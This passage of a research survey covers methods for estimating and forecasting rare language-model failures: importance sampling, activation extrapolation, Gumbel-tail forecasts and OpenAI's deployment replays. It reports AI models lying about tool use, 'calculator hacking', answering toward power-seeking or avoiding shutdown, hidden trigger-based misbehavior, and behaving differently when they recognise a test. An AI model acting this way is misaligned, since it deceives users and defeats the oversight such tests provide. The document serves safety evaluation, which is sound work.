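The methods in the previous section all depend on seeing some failures, even if only an altered model produces them. Sometimes a tester can't get any. A model might misbehave only on inputs that nobody knows how to write, and no number of responses to other prompts would reveal the misbehavior.

Wu and Hilton studied a small version of this problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate a probability that is too small to measure with the available number of naive samples. In their experiments, the failure is a small transformer outputting one chosen token, the target, at temperature 0. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, each of which draws every token independently. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal digits, another produces a jumble of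 English words, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation.

For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, according to their $2^{32}$ reference samples. Each method could use compute equivalent to about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model per target. With that many naive samples, the chance of seeing a target at least once is 48% at the top of the probability range and about 1 in 15,000 at the bottom.

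### Searching for inputs that trigger the failure

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to the inputs instead of the outputs.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each input token separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at position $i$ would raise the target's logit on average. If that score is $s_i(x_i)$ and the token's original probability is $p_i(x_i)$, the new probability is proportional to

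$$p_i(x_i)\,\exp\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right),$$

where a smaller $T$ favors high-scoring tokens more strongly. This misses combinations, such as a model that outputs the target only when the last two input tokens match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it scores whole inputs by the target's logit. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time. To find promising replacements, it uses a gradient-based algorithm that other researchers developed to find jailbreaks.

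Both methods return zero if they never find an input that triggers the target.

### Recombining ordinary activations

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of failure without searching for failures. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values, and calculates the estimate from the tail of that distribution. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the more accurate of Wu and Hilton's two versions.

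QLD uses the model's last activation, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes the logits for all 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary. The target token wins whenever this activation falls in a certain region $S$. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the last activation for each.
2. Whiten the activations, which means changing coordinates so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
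3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that makes the model output the target. Split each activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$ and report the share of combinations that fall in $S$.

The estimate is therefore

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\left\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\right\}.$$

Hilton illustrates the idea with shapes. If the samples are a red triangle and a blue circle, the method also checks a blue triangle and a red circle. Checking all $n^2$ combinations takes little computation because, for each $b$, the values of $a$ that make the target win form a single interval. A program can sort the $a$ values once and count how many fall inside each interval.

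With 65,536 samples, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so the smallest nonzero estimate is about 1 in 4.3 billion, compared with 1 in 65,536 for naive sampling.

Suppose the model produces the target only when $a$ is in the top 1 in 10,000 of its values and $b$ falls in a region that also has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the two are independent, the true probability is 1 in 100 million. Among 65,536 activations, about 6.6 will have a large enough $a$ and about 6.6 will have a suitable $b$, but almost certainly none will have both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about 43 successes in 4.3 billion pairs, or 1 in 100 million. The relative error is about 57%, because the 43 successes all come from about 13 activations. Naive sampling would still need about 300 million samples to match that error.

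The number of samples saved depends on how evenly the rarity is split between the two parts. If $a$ had to be in its top 1 in a million and $b$ in a region it reaches 1% of the time, the true probability would be the same. But 94% of the time, no sampled activation would have a large enough $a$, and the estimate would be zero.

#### When the two parts are dependent

Whitening makes $a$ and $b$ uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent, especially at their extremes. Suppose $b$ is suitable 1% of the time when $a$ is large, instead of 0.01% of the time. The true probability is then 1 in a million, but QLD still gives about 1 in 100 million. The error would probably be undetectable in the data, because such joint extremes are too rare to noticeably affect the correlation, and there is a 94% chance that none of the 65,536 samples would produce the target.

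QLD can also overestimate the probability. If a large $a$ and a suitable $b$ never occur together, the true probability is zero, but QLD still gives 1 in 100 million. In either case, more samples make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true value.

The fourth method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), is a simple baseline. It measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a Gaussian to that gap, and calculates the probability that the gap closes. The result is very sensitive to the assumed shape of the tail. If a gap of zero lies 5.6 standard deviations from the mean, a Gaussian gives a probability of 1 in 100 million. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has heavier tails, gives about 1 in 2,500. Hilton says his team began by modeling the logits as Gaussian and found that the bulk of the distribution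 poorly predicted its tails.

### How the four methods ranked

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, it is

$$D(q,p) = \frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so a tenfold error counts equally at 1 in 100,000 and at 1 in a billion. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. It penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

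In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, both input searches, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD was barely better than using one well-chosen constant as the estimate for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models being less linear and more sensitive to combinations of tokens. The results varied a good deal between input distributions.

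This ranking compares the methods' estimates after a correction that nobody could make for a real failure, because it requires knowing the true probabilities of similar failures. Some methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$ before scoring it. They chose the constants for each method and distribution to minimize the loss against the true probabilities, holding out one token at a time so that no token's own probability influenced its adjustment. The constant $b$ turns every zero into a sensible positive number, and the other constants can remove a consistent bias.

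### Why extrapolate at all?

The Alignment Research Center remains more interested in activation extrapolation than in input search, because a search gives a useful estimate only if it finds an input that triggers the failure.

Its clearest example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose the failure is a hash that begins with 100 zeros. No practical search would find an input that produces one. But if we treat the bits as fair coin flips, the probability is $2^{-100}$, about 1 in $10^{30}$, and we have no particular reason to doubt this estimate.

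A language model might also respond to a cue that no search finds, such as the year in Hilton's 2032 example. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect the test from other details that don't fit. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that the tester doesn't know how to fill in, such as the president's name. He imagines finding three neurons in the model that each respond to one detail, and seeing that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once.

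If each of the three neurons fires on 1 in 1,000 of the randomized inputs, independently of the others, all three fire together on 1 in a billion. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly not include such an input. But each neuron would fire about 65 times, enough to estimate the joint probability with a relative error of about 21%.

Independence is plausible here only because the tester randomized the details separately. In genuine articles from 2032, all the details would be right at once, and the model might misbehave every time. We could not infer that rate from an estimate of 1 in a billion. The estimate would still be a useful warning that the model contains such a mechanism, and Hilton plans to use estimates of this kind to reject models that have one.

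QLD probably could not provide this warning. If none of the sampled inputs triggers the mechanism, the last activations may contain no trace of it, in which case recombining them would not help. An estimator would need to examine the earlier layers and work out what would happen if the three neurons fired together. Hilton says the methods his team hopes to develop would make much more use of those layers.

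### How far the experiment is from the real problem

The targets in the experiment are single tokens, and the largest model has four layers. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. Deception and sabotage usually involve long outputs or a series of actions. Real prompts also don't consist of independently drawn tokens. QLD and GLD would work on other input distributions without modification, but ITGIS would not.

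The benchmark also excludes the cases that motivate extrapolation. Every target had to appear in the reference samples, so a failure that no search could find would never have been in the test. The success of the input searches is therefore good evidence about failures that are merely rare, but weak evidence about hidden ones.

In principle, the definition of the problem covers longer outputs. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a model writes code, and the output counts as a failure if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains a bug. But an estimator would then have to model the whole process of writing the code and GPT-4's judgment of it. A comment on the center's earlier work, *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, argues that estimating tail risk is much harder for a chain of thought than for a single run of the model. Each time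 the model picks a token, it turns a smooth range of activations into one discrete choice, which is hard to approximate. A method that modeled activations layer by layer would take 4 steps for one token from the largest model in the experiment, but 100,000 steps for 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 layers.

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the center's goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which Hilton explains as follows. Whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that reasons from the network's structure should be able to do at least as well. The algorithm might need a hint about that structure, because a hidden backdoor, for example, could be infeasible to detect without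 one.

So far, the best evidence comes from networks with no learned structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method approximates how each layer changes the input distribution by tracking the mean, the variance and some higher-order statistics. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, this is more accurate than sampling for wide networks, without running the network at all. It can also outperform sampling on some rare events. Trained language models will be much harder because, as Hilton says, an algorithm would have to find and use everything they have learned.

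### Splitting in activation space

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu revisited Wu and Hilton's benchmark with a new estimator and a new score in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies splitting to the last activation instead of to partial responses.

The method scores an activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target becomes the top token when the score reaches zero. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and keeps the 40% with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, then moves each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the cutoff for that 40%. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept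 in each round. Twenty rounds at 40% give $0.4^{20}$, or about 1 in 90 million.

The random steps need a rule for which activations are plausible. GA-AMLS uses a distribution fitted to 65,536 ordinary activations, so it estimates the probability of failure under that fitted distribution. By default, it treats the whitened coordinates as independent, each following a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The method therefore replaces QLD's independence assumption with a different one.

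Parulekar and Liu tested how much the fitted tails matter on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal distribution, which was the hardest. With the default tails, one of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low. Six were too low by that much with ten degrees of freedom, which makes the tails thinner, and 11 were with a bell curve. A version in which the coordinates could be extreme together had no errors that large, which suggests that the independence assumption caused at least some of the underestimates.

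GA-AMLS and QLD can also count activations that no real input would produce, so a tester who got a worrying estimate from either would still want to look for a real input that triggers the failure.

### A different score, a different ranking

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score all the methods without the adjustment that relies on the true probabilities, which means that an estimate of zero needs a finite penalty. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss for one token is

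$$B_\varepsilon(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when $p$ is zero. When the exponent $\alpha$ is above 1.5, underestimates add more to the loss than equally large overestimates, and when it is below 1.5, they add less. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

The average over tokens weights each loss by $q^{\alpha-2-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0$, an error by a given factor counts about equally however rare the token is. With $\gamma = 1$, the same error counts about ten times as much for a token that is ten times rarer.

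At $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, the loss is about 3 for an estimate off by a factor of ten in either direction and about 16 for a factor of 100. With the chosen $\varepsilon$, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 103 when the true probability is 1 in 100 million. The Itakura–Saito loss is 94 for an estimate 100 times too low and 3.6 for one 100 times too high.

The loss for a single token is a proper scoring rule, but with the weighting, a forecaster that is unsure of $q$ can improve its expected score by reporting something other than its honest estimate. Suppose it considers 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million equally likely. Its honest estimate is the average, about 1 in 2 million. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, its best expected score comes from reporting 1 in 10 million, because the weight is larger when the true probability is smaller.

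The table gives the average losses with $\gamma = 0$, where lower is better.

| Method | Equal penalties ($\alpha = 1.5$): 1, 2 and 4 layers | Underestimates cost more ($\alpha = 2$): 1, 2 and 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |

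When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS does clearly better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two are nearly tied on the two-layer model. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD does better on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, which this loss penalizes lightly, while GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth but sometimes far too low. A single estimate that is 1,000 times too low has a loss of almost 1,000, so a few such estimates can determine which method scores better.

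The input searches do far worse than QLD under both scores, the opposite of Wu and Hilton's ranking, probably mainly because nothing now corrects their zeros. The penalty for a zero depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, so the exact size of the gap means little. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. It seems that the input searches provide useful information about which tokens are rarer, but that their raw estimates are often unusable.

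None of the methods is accurate by ordinary standards. On the one-layer model, QLD's average loss of 67 is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 1,300. For GA-AMLS, the factor is about 110. Large errors dominate these averages, so a typical estimate is better, but a developer could not use either method to determine whether a change to the model had halved a failure rate.

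Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing a method by how bad each kind of error would be. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer QLD, which tends to overestimate, because a false alarm is better than a missed risk. QLD is also much faster, taking 1.3 seconds per token on the two-layer model compared with 408 seconds for GA-AMLS. But an estimator that is routinely hundreds of times too high would also flag many safe models. QLD's tendency to overestimate was observed in three tiny models, and the method doesn't guarantee it, since dependence between the two parts can push the estimate either way.

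Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal these errors. In five runs on the same token, GA-AMLS estimates typically varied by no more than about 25%, and QLD's by less than 10%, even when both were wrong by orders of magnitude. A better check is to try the methods on tokens common enough for naive sampling to measure, which is how Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS. But the method that does best on those tokens can be the wrong choice for the rarest ones. On the two-layer model, with equal penalties, QLD had a loss of 15 for tokens with probabilities above about 1 in 2 million, compared with 89 for GA-AMLS. For tokens below about 1 in 200 million, QLD's loss was 108 and GA-AMLS's was 18.

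## Can a small test forecast failures in deployment?

Predicting failures in deployment from a test before release involves two separate problems. The first is extrapolating to more queries of the same kind, such as estimating how bad the worst failure in 100,000 queries will be after 1,000 queries caused no serious failure. Statistical theory helps with this. The second is applying the measured rate to real use, where people send different queries and the model may behave differently because nobody is testing it. How well the rate transfers depends mostly on how similar the test is to real use, and testing more queries of the same kind doesn't make it more similar.

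### Extrapolating to more queries

A query that produces no failures in a test still has some probability of producing one, called its elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures in deployment. Most of the danger in a large set of queries usually comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they predict how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

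The method has three steps. First, it converts each query's elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Second, it takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line,

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries that score at least $\psi$. Third, it extends the line to the point where $S = 1/n$, which gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ queries, and converts that score back into a probability.

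The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. For one family, the Gumbel, the logarithm of $S$ is almost exactly linear far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to this family, by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, but they don't prove it.

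Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. (A single test of 1,000 queries can provide both values, because its tenth-highest value is roughly the expected highest value among 100.) The score rises by 0.41 when the number of queries increases tenfold, and the forecast score rises by the same amount for each further tenfold increase.

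| Queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (test) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Someone who found the worst of the 100,000 queries and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Extending a line through the logarithms of the probabilities, rather than their double logarithms, would have given 1% and then 100%, so the forecast depends heavily on this choice.

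#### Results for misuse

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

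In most of these experiments, the harmful behavior was a single fixed sentence containing a key fact about the substance. A model's token probabilities give the chance of that exact sentence in one pass, without sampling. This made it practical to check the forecasts against the true values for all the deployment queries.

Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel-tail method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

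The average error of the Gumbel-tail method was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold between 10% and 90%, in cases where the test contained almost no such queries. They forecast aggregate risk too, which is the chance of at least one harmful output across all the queries. The table shows the average errors converted into factors.

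| Quantity | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The log-normal method does especially badly in the second row because a moderate error in the height of the tail produces a very large error in how often the tail crosses a threshold. The Gumbel-tail method is better on all three, but a 19-fold error is still as large as the difference between a 5% and a 95% chance of a harmful output.

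#### Results for power-seeking

The second set of experiments tested for misaligned choices in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With each prompt, the same model answered multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option. There were 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information outside its developer's control. In one question about power, a government agency asks for help, and the misaligned answer is to create new policies instead of analyzing data for existing ones.

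Here the forecast concerned the system prompt that made the misaligned answer most likely. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. A forecast is most useful when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method, so the advantage was smaller. When the researchers averaged over random groups of questions, the two methods did about equally well.

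These probabilities are large compared with those of rare failures, and forecasts with an error of 5 percentage points can't establish whether a behavior occurs once in 10,000 rollouts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may also be a poor predictor of what it would do as an agent.

#### How far to trust the line

The forecast uses only ten points and is sensitive to each of them. In the worked example, the highest probability among the 1,000 test queries was 1 in 10,000, and the forecast for 100,000 queries was 1.7%. The forecast would have been 3.9% if that highest probability had been 1 in 5,000, and 0.6% if it had been 1 in 20,000.

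The quantity being forecast also varies by chance from one deployment to another. Even if the line in the example is exactly right, the highest probability among 100,000 queries would fall between 0.9% and 6.4% in only eight deployments out of ten. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty ranges to their forecasts but don't include them.

A more serious problem is that the top ten test queries may not come from the part of the tail that determines the risk in deployment. Suppose that one query in 50,000 uses a phrasing that elicits the harmful behavior half the time, for reasons unrelated to what makes the other queries dangerous. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the fitted line would not account for them. A deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

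Another weakness is that the method measures the probability of a fixed sentence. This may be far lower than the probability of a useful answer in any wording, and the distributions of the two probabilities may have differently shaped tails. Angell and colleagues criticize the method on both grounds.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. They drew 100 answers per query, or 500 where failures were rare, and made forecasts for up to 10,000 queries. The average error was about 1.5-fold, compared with 3-fold for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When no test query exceeded 50% but a deployment query did, they forecast this 75% of the time.

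The smaller error is encouraging, but it comes partly from the narrower range. With 100 answers per query, the lowest nonzero estimate is 1%, so there is much less room for error than with probabilities of one in a million. Noise also creates a false tail. If 1,000 queries all had a true probability of 1%, the highest estimate after 100 answers each would typically be 5% or 6%, and the line would extrapolate to even higher values, although no query's true probability exceeds 1%.

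Measuring very low elicitation probabilities by naive sampling would take so many samples that the test would no longer be small. A forecast for real harmful answers therefore depends on a method that estimates each query's probability with less compute, such as importance sampling, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the forecast.

All of these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. The simulated attackers didn't adapt, whereas a real attacker would notice which phrasings almost work and write more like them. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

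#### Forecasting without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast, using their importance-sampling estimates instead of a fixed sentence. If $F(\tau)$ is the fraction of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 5 of 2,300 test queries each have a probability above 10% of eliciting the harmful behavior, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will also exceed 10%.

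They applied this to the 7,725 rewrites from their paraphrase experiment, using a random 30% as the test and the other 70% as the deployment. The forecasts matched the deployment set well at several thresholds. This is a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test. Also, if no test query exceeds $\tau$, the formula gives zero probability that any new query will, no matter how many there are, although by the rule of three about seven of the 5,400 deployment queries could still exceed it.

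The split makes the task easier in another way. With 25 paraphrases per request, a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both the test and deployment sets. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests but weak evidence about new requests. The reference values for the deployment set also presumably came from the same steering method as the test values. If that method missed some kinds of failure in both sets, the forecast would still have looked accurate.

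### Replaying real conversations

None of this helps if real queries differ from test queries. *Deployment Simulation*, the OpenAI method that Williams and colleagues describe, addresses this by taking its test inputs from real use. It samples conversations between users and the previous model, cuts each off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A language-model judge then counts the failures. After release, the same judge counts failures in the new model's real conversations, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

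The study covers four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), so the results apply mainly to consumer chat.

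#### Were the predictions fixed in advance?

The forecasts for the three models before GPT-5.4 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team improved the simulation, and on April 20 it registered the new predictions used in the main analysis. The most important protection is that no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day.

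The original forecasts didn't do significantly better than either baseline. The revised forecasts clearly outperformed one of them ($p = 0.006$), but the team then found an error that had understated this baseline's performance. After correction, the result is borderline ($p = 0.047$), and Williams and colleagues say that it shouldn't count as confirmatory.

#### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a similar median of 1.47-fold over its 20 categories, and 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

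| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. For calculator hacking, it predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. OpenAI's own summary says that errors in the tail can be "roughly 10x larger", which fairly describes the results in general but understates the error in this case.

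The simulation's median error was 1.5-fold, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gives a median error of 1.53-fold on the same 20 categories, with a worst error of only about 5-fold. On the test that the team had registered, the simulation did no better than this assumption ($p = 0.66$). That test weights common behaviors heavily, so fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking largely determined the result.

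The simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is roughly what we should want from a forecast, since a developer mainly needs warning of changes. But nobody knows before release which behaviors will change, so a developer who relied on the simulation would also have to accept its errors on the stable ones.

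The other baseline, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 large changes in the rate of prohibited content. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 changes come from GPT-5.4. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses are ties on extremism, where it recorded no failures for any model. With the smaller changes included, the simulation predicted 20 of 27 correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 16. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the percentages in the paper's headline comparison make the gap look more certain than it is.

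The same judge labeled both the simulated and the real replies, so these errors measure how well the simulation predicts the judge's labels. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 replies would add 10 per 100,000 to both rates and make them look more alike. The judge must make fewer false flags than this in several of the rarer categories, because their total rates are below 10 per 100,000.

#### Where the errors came from

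Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to separate errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by changes in what users ask. Any gap between the simulated rates and the model's real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the large errors, and with a perfect simulation environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause of the simulation errors was that they generated replies with different software than the one that serves users, which they have since fixed.

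A bigger sample wouldn't have fixed the forecast for calculator hacking. There were about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay. At the rate GPT-5.4 later showed, these should have produced about 70 cases, but the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to only three or four. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, and if the simulated tool behaved differently from the real one, ten times as many replays would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

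Agents make this harder because a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original run, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. When a model was shown a real and a simulated run and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. That rate was 11.6% when the simulator didn't have the extra information. This suggests that agent runs can be simulated realistically, but the paper doesn't compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 agents with what they later did.

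Failure rates change during a deployment, which would make them hard to forecast even with a perfect simulation. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to system prompts during a deployment.

#### The lowest measurable rate

OpenAI puts the method's limit at failures that occur once in 200,000 messages, which is optimistic because 200,000 replays would contain only one such failure on average. The rarest behavior in the GPT-5.4 comparison occurred about once in 45,000 replies, and the forecast for it was within 25%.

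Finding new kinds of misbehavior takes more data than measuring known ones. The team assumed that its audit would detect any new behavior that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten such behaviors. Under those assumptions, 700,000 real conversations were enough to rule out new behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new behaviors in GPT-5.4. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where that behavior was fairly common.

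Replaying conversations is still naive sampling, so it needs just as many samples to measure rare behaviors. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the risky conversations and correcting for it afterward, which would be importance sampling over inputs.

#### Using public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real failure rates.

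Forecasts made with WildChat were less accurate than those made with recent ChatGPT data, but still useful. In Williams and colleagues' version of the experiment, which covered three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT data. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. By the rule of three, a behavior had to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the replays.

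Forecasts from WildChat conversations were least accurate for the behaviors most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Average errors were about 37 times larger for these behaviors than for others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that average, since many forecasts were within a factor of 11. But it makes sense that errors were larger here, because most WildChat conversations are short and few involve tools. An outside auditor worried about sabotage by agents would learn little from these conversations.

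Sheahan and Carroll also had a judge check the replies of 15 models from four companies for any misaligned behavior. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehavior, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. One explanation is that models with more everyday failures also have more serious ones. The other is that Petri's overall score also mostly reflects everyday failures, in which case the agreement provides little information about rare, serious ones.

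### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a source of error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model treats a share $t$ of test rollouts as tests, and a share $d$ of deployment rollouts as tests by mistake. It fails at rate $r_T$ when it believes it is in a test and $r_D$ when it believes it is in real use. If the tasks are otherwise the same, then

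$$r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{deployment}} = (t-d)(r_T - r_D).$$

Running more test rollouts doesn't narrow the gap between a model's failure rates in testing and deployment. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 rollouts when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. It recognizes 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Its measured failure rate will approach one in a million, but its deployment rate is 95 times higher. A hundred million test rollouts would estimate the test failure rate to within about 10% but provide no information about how much higher the deployment rate is.

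A test can also overestimate the failure rate in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it knows that its actions have no consequences.

#### How often models notice

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from real use or a test. Monitors also checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

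| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
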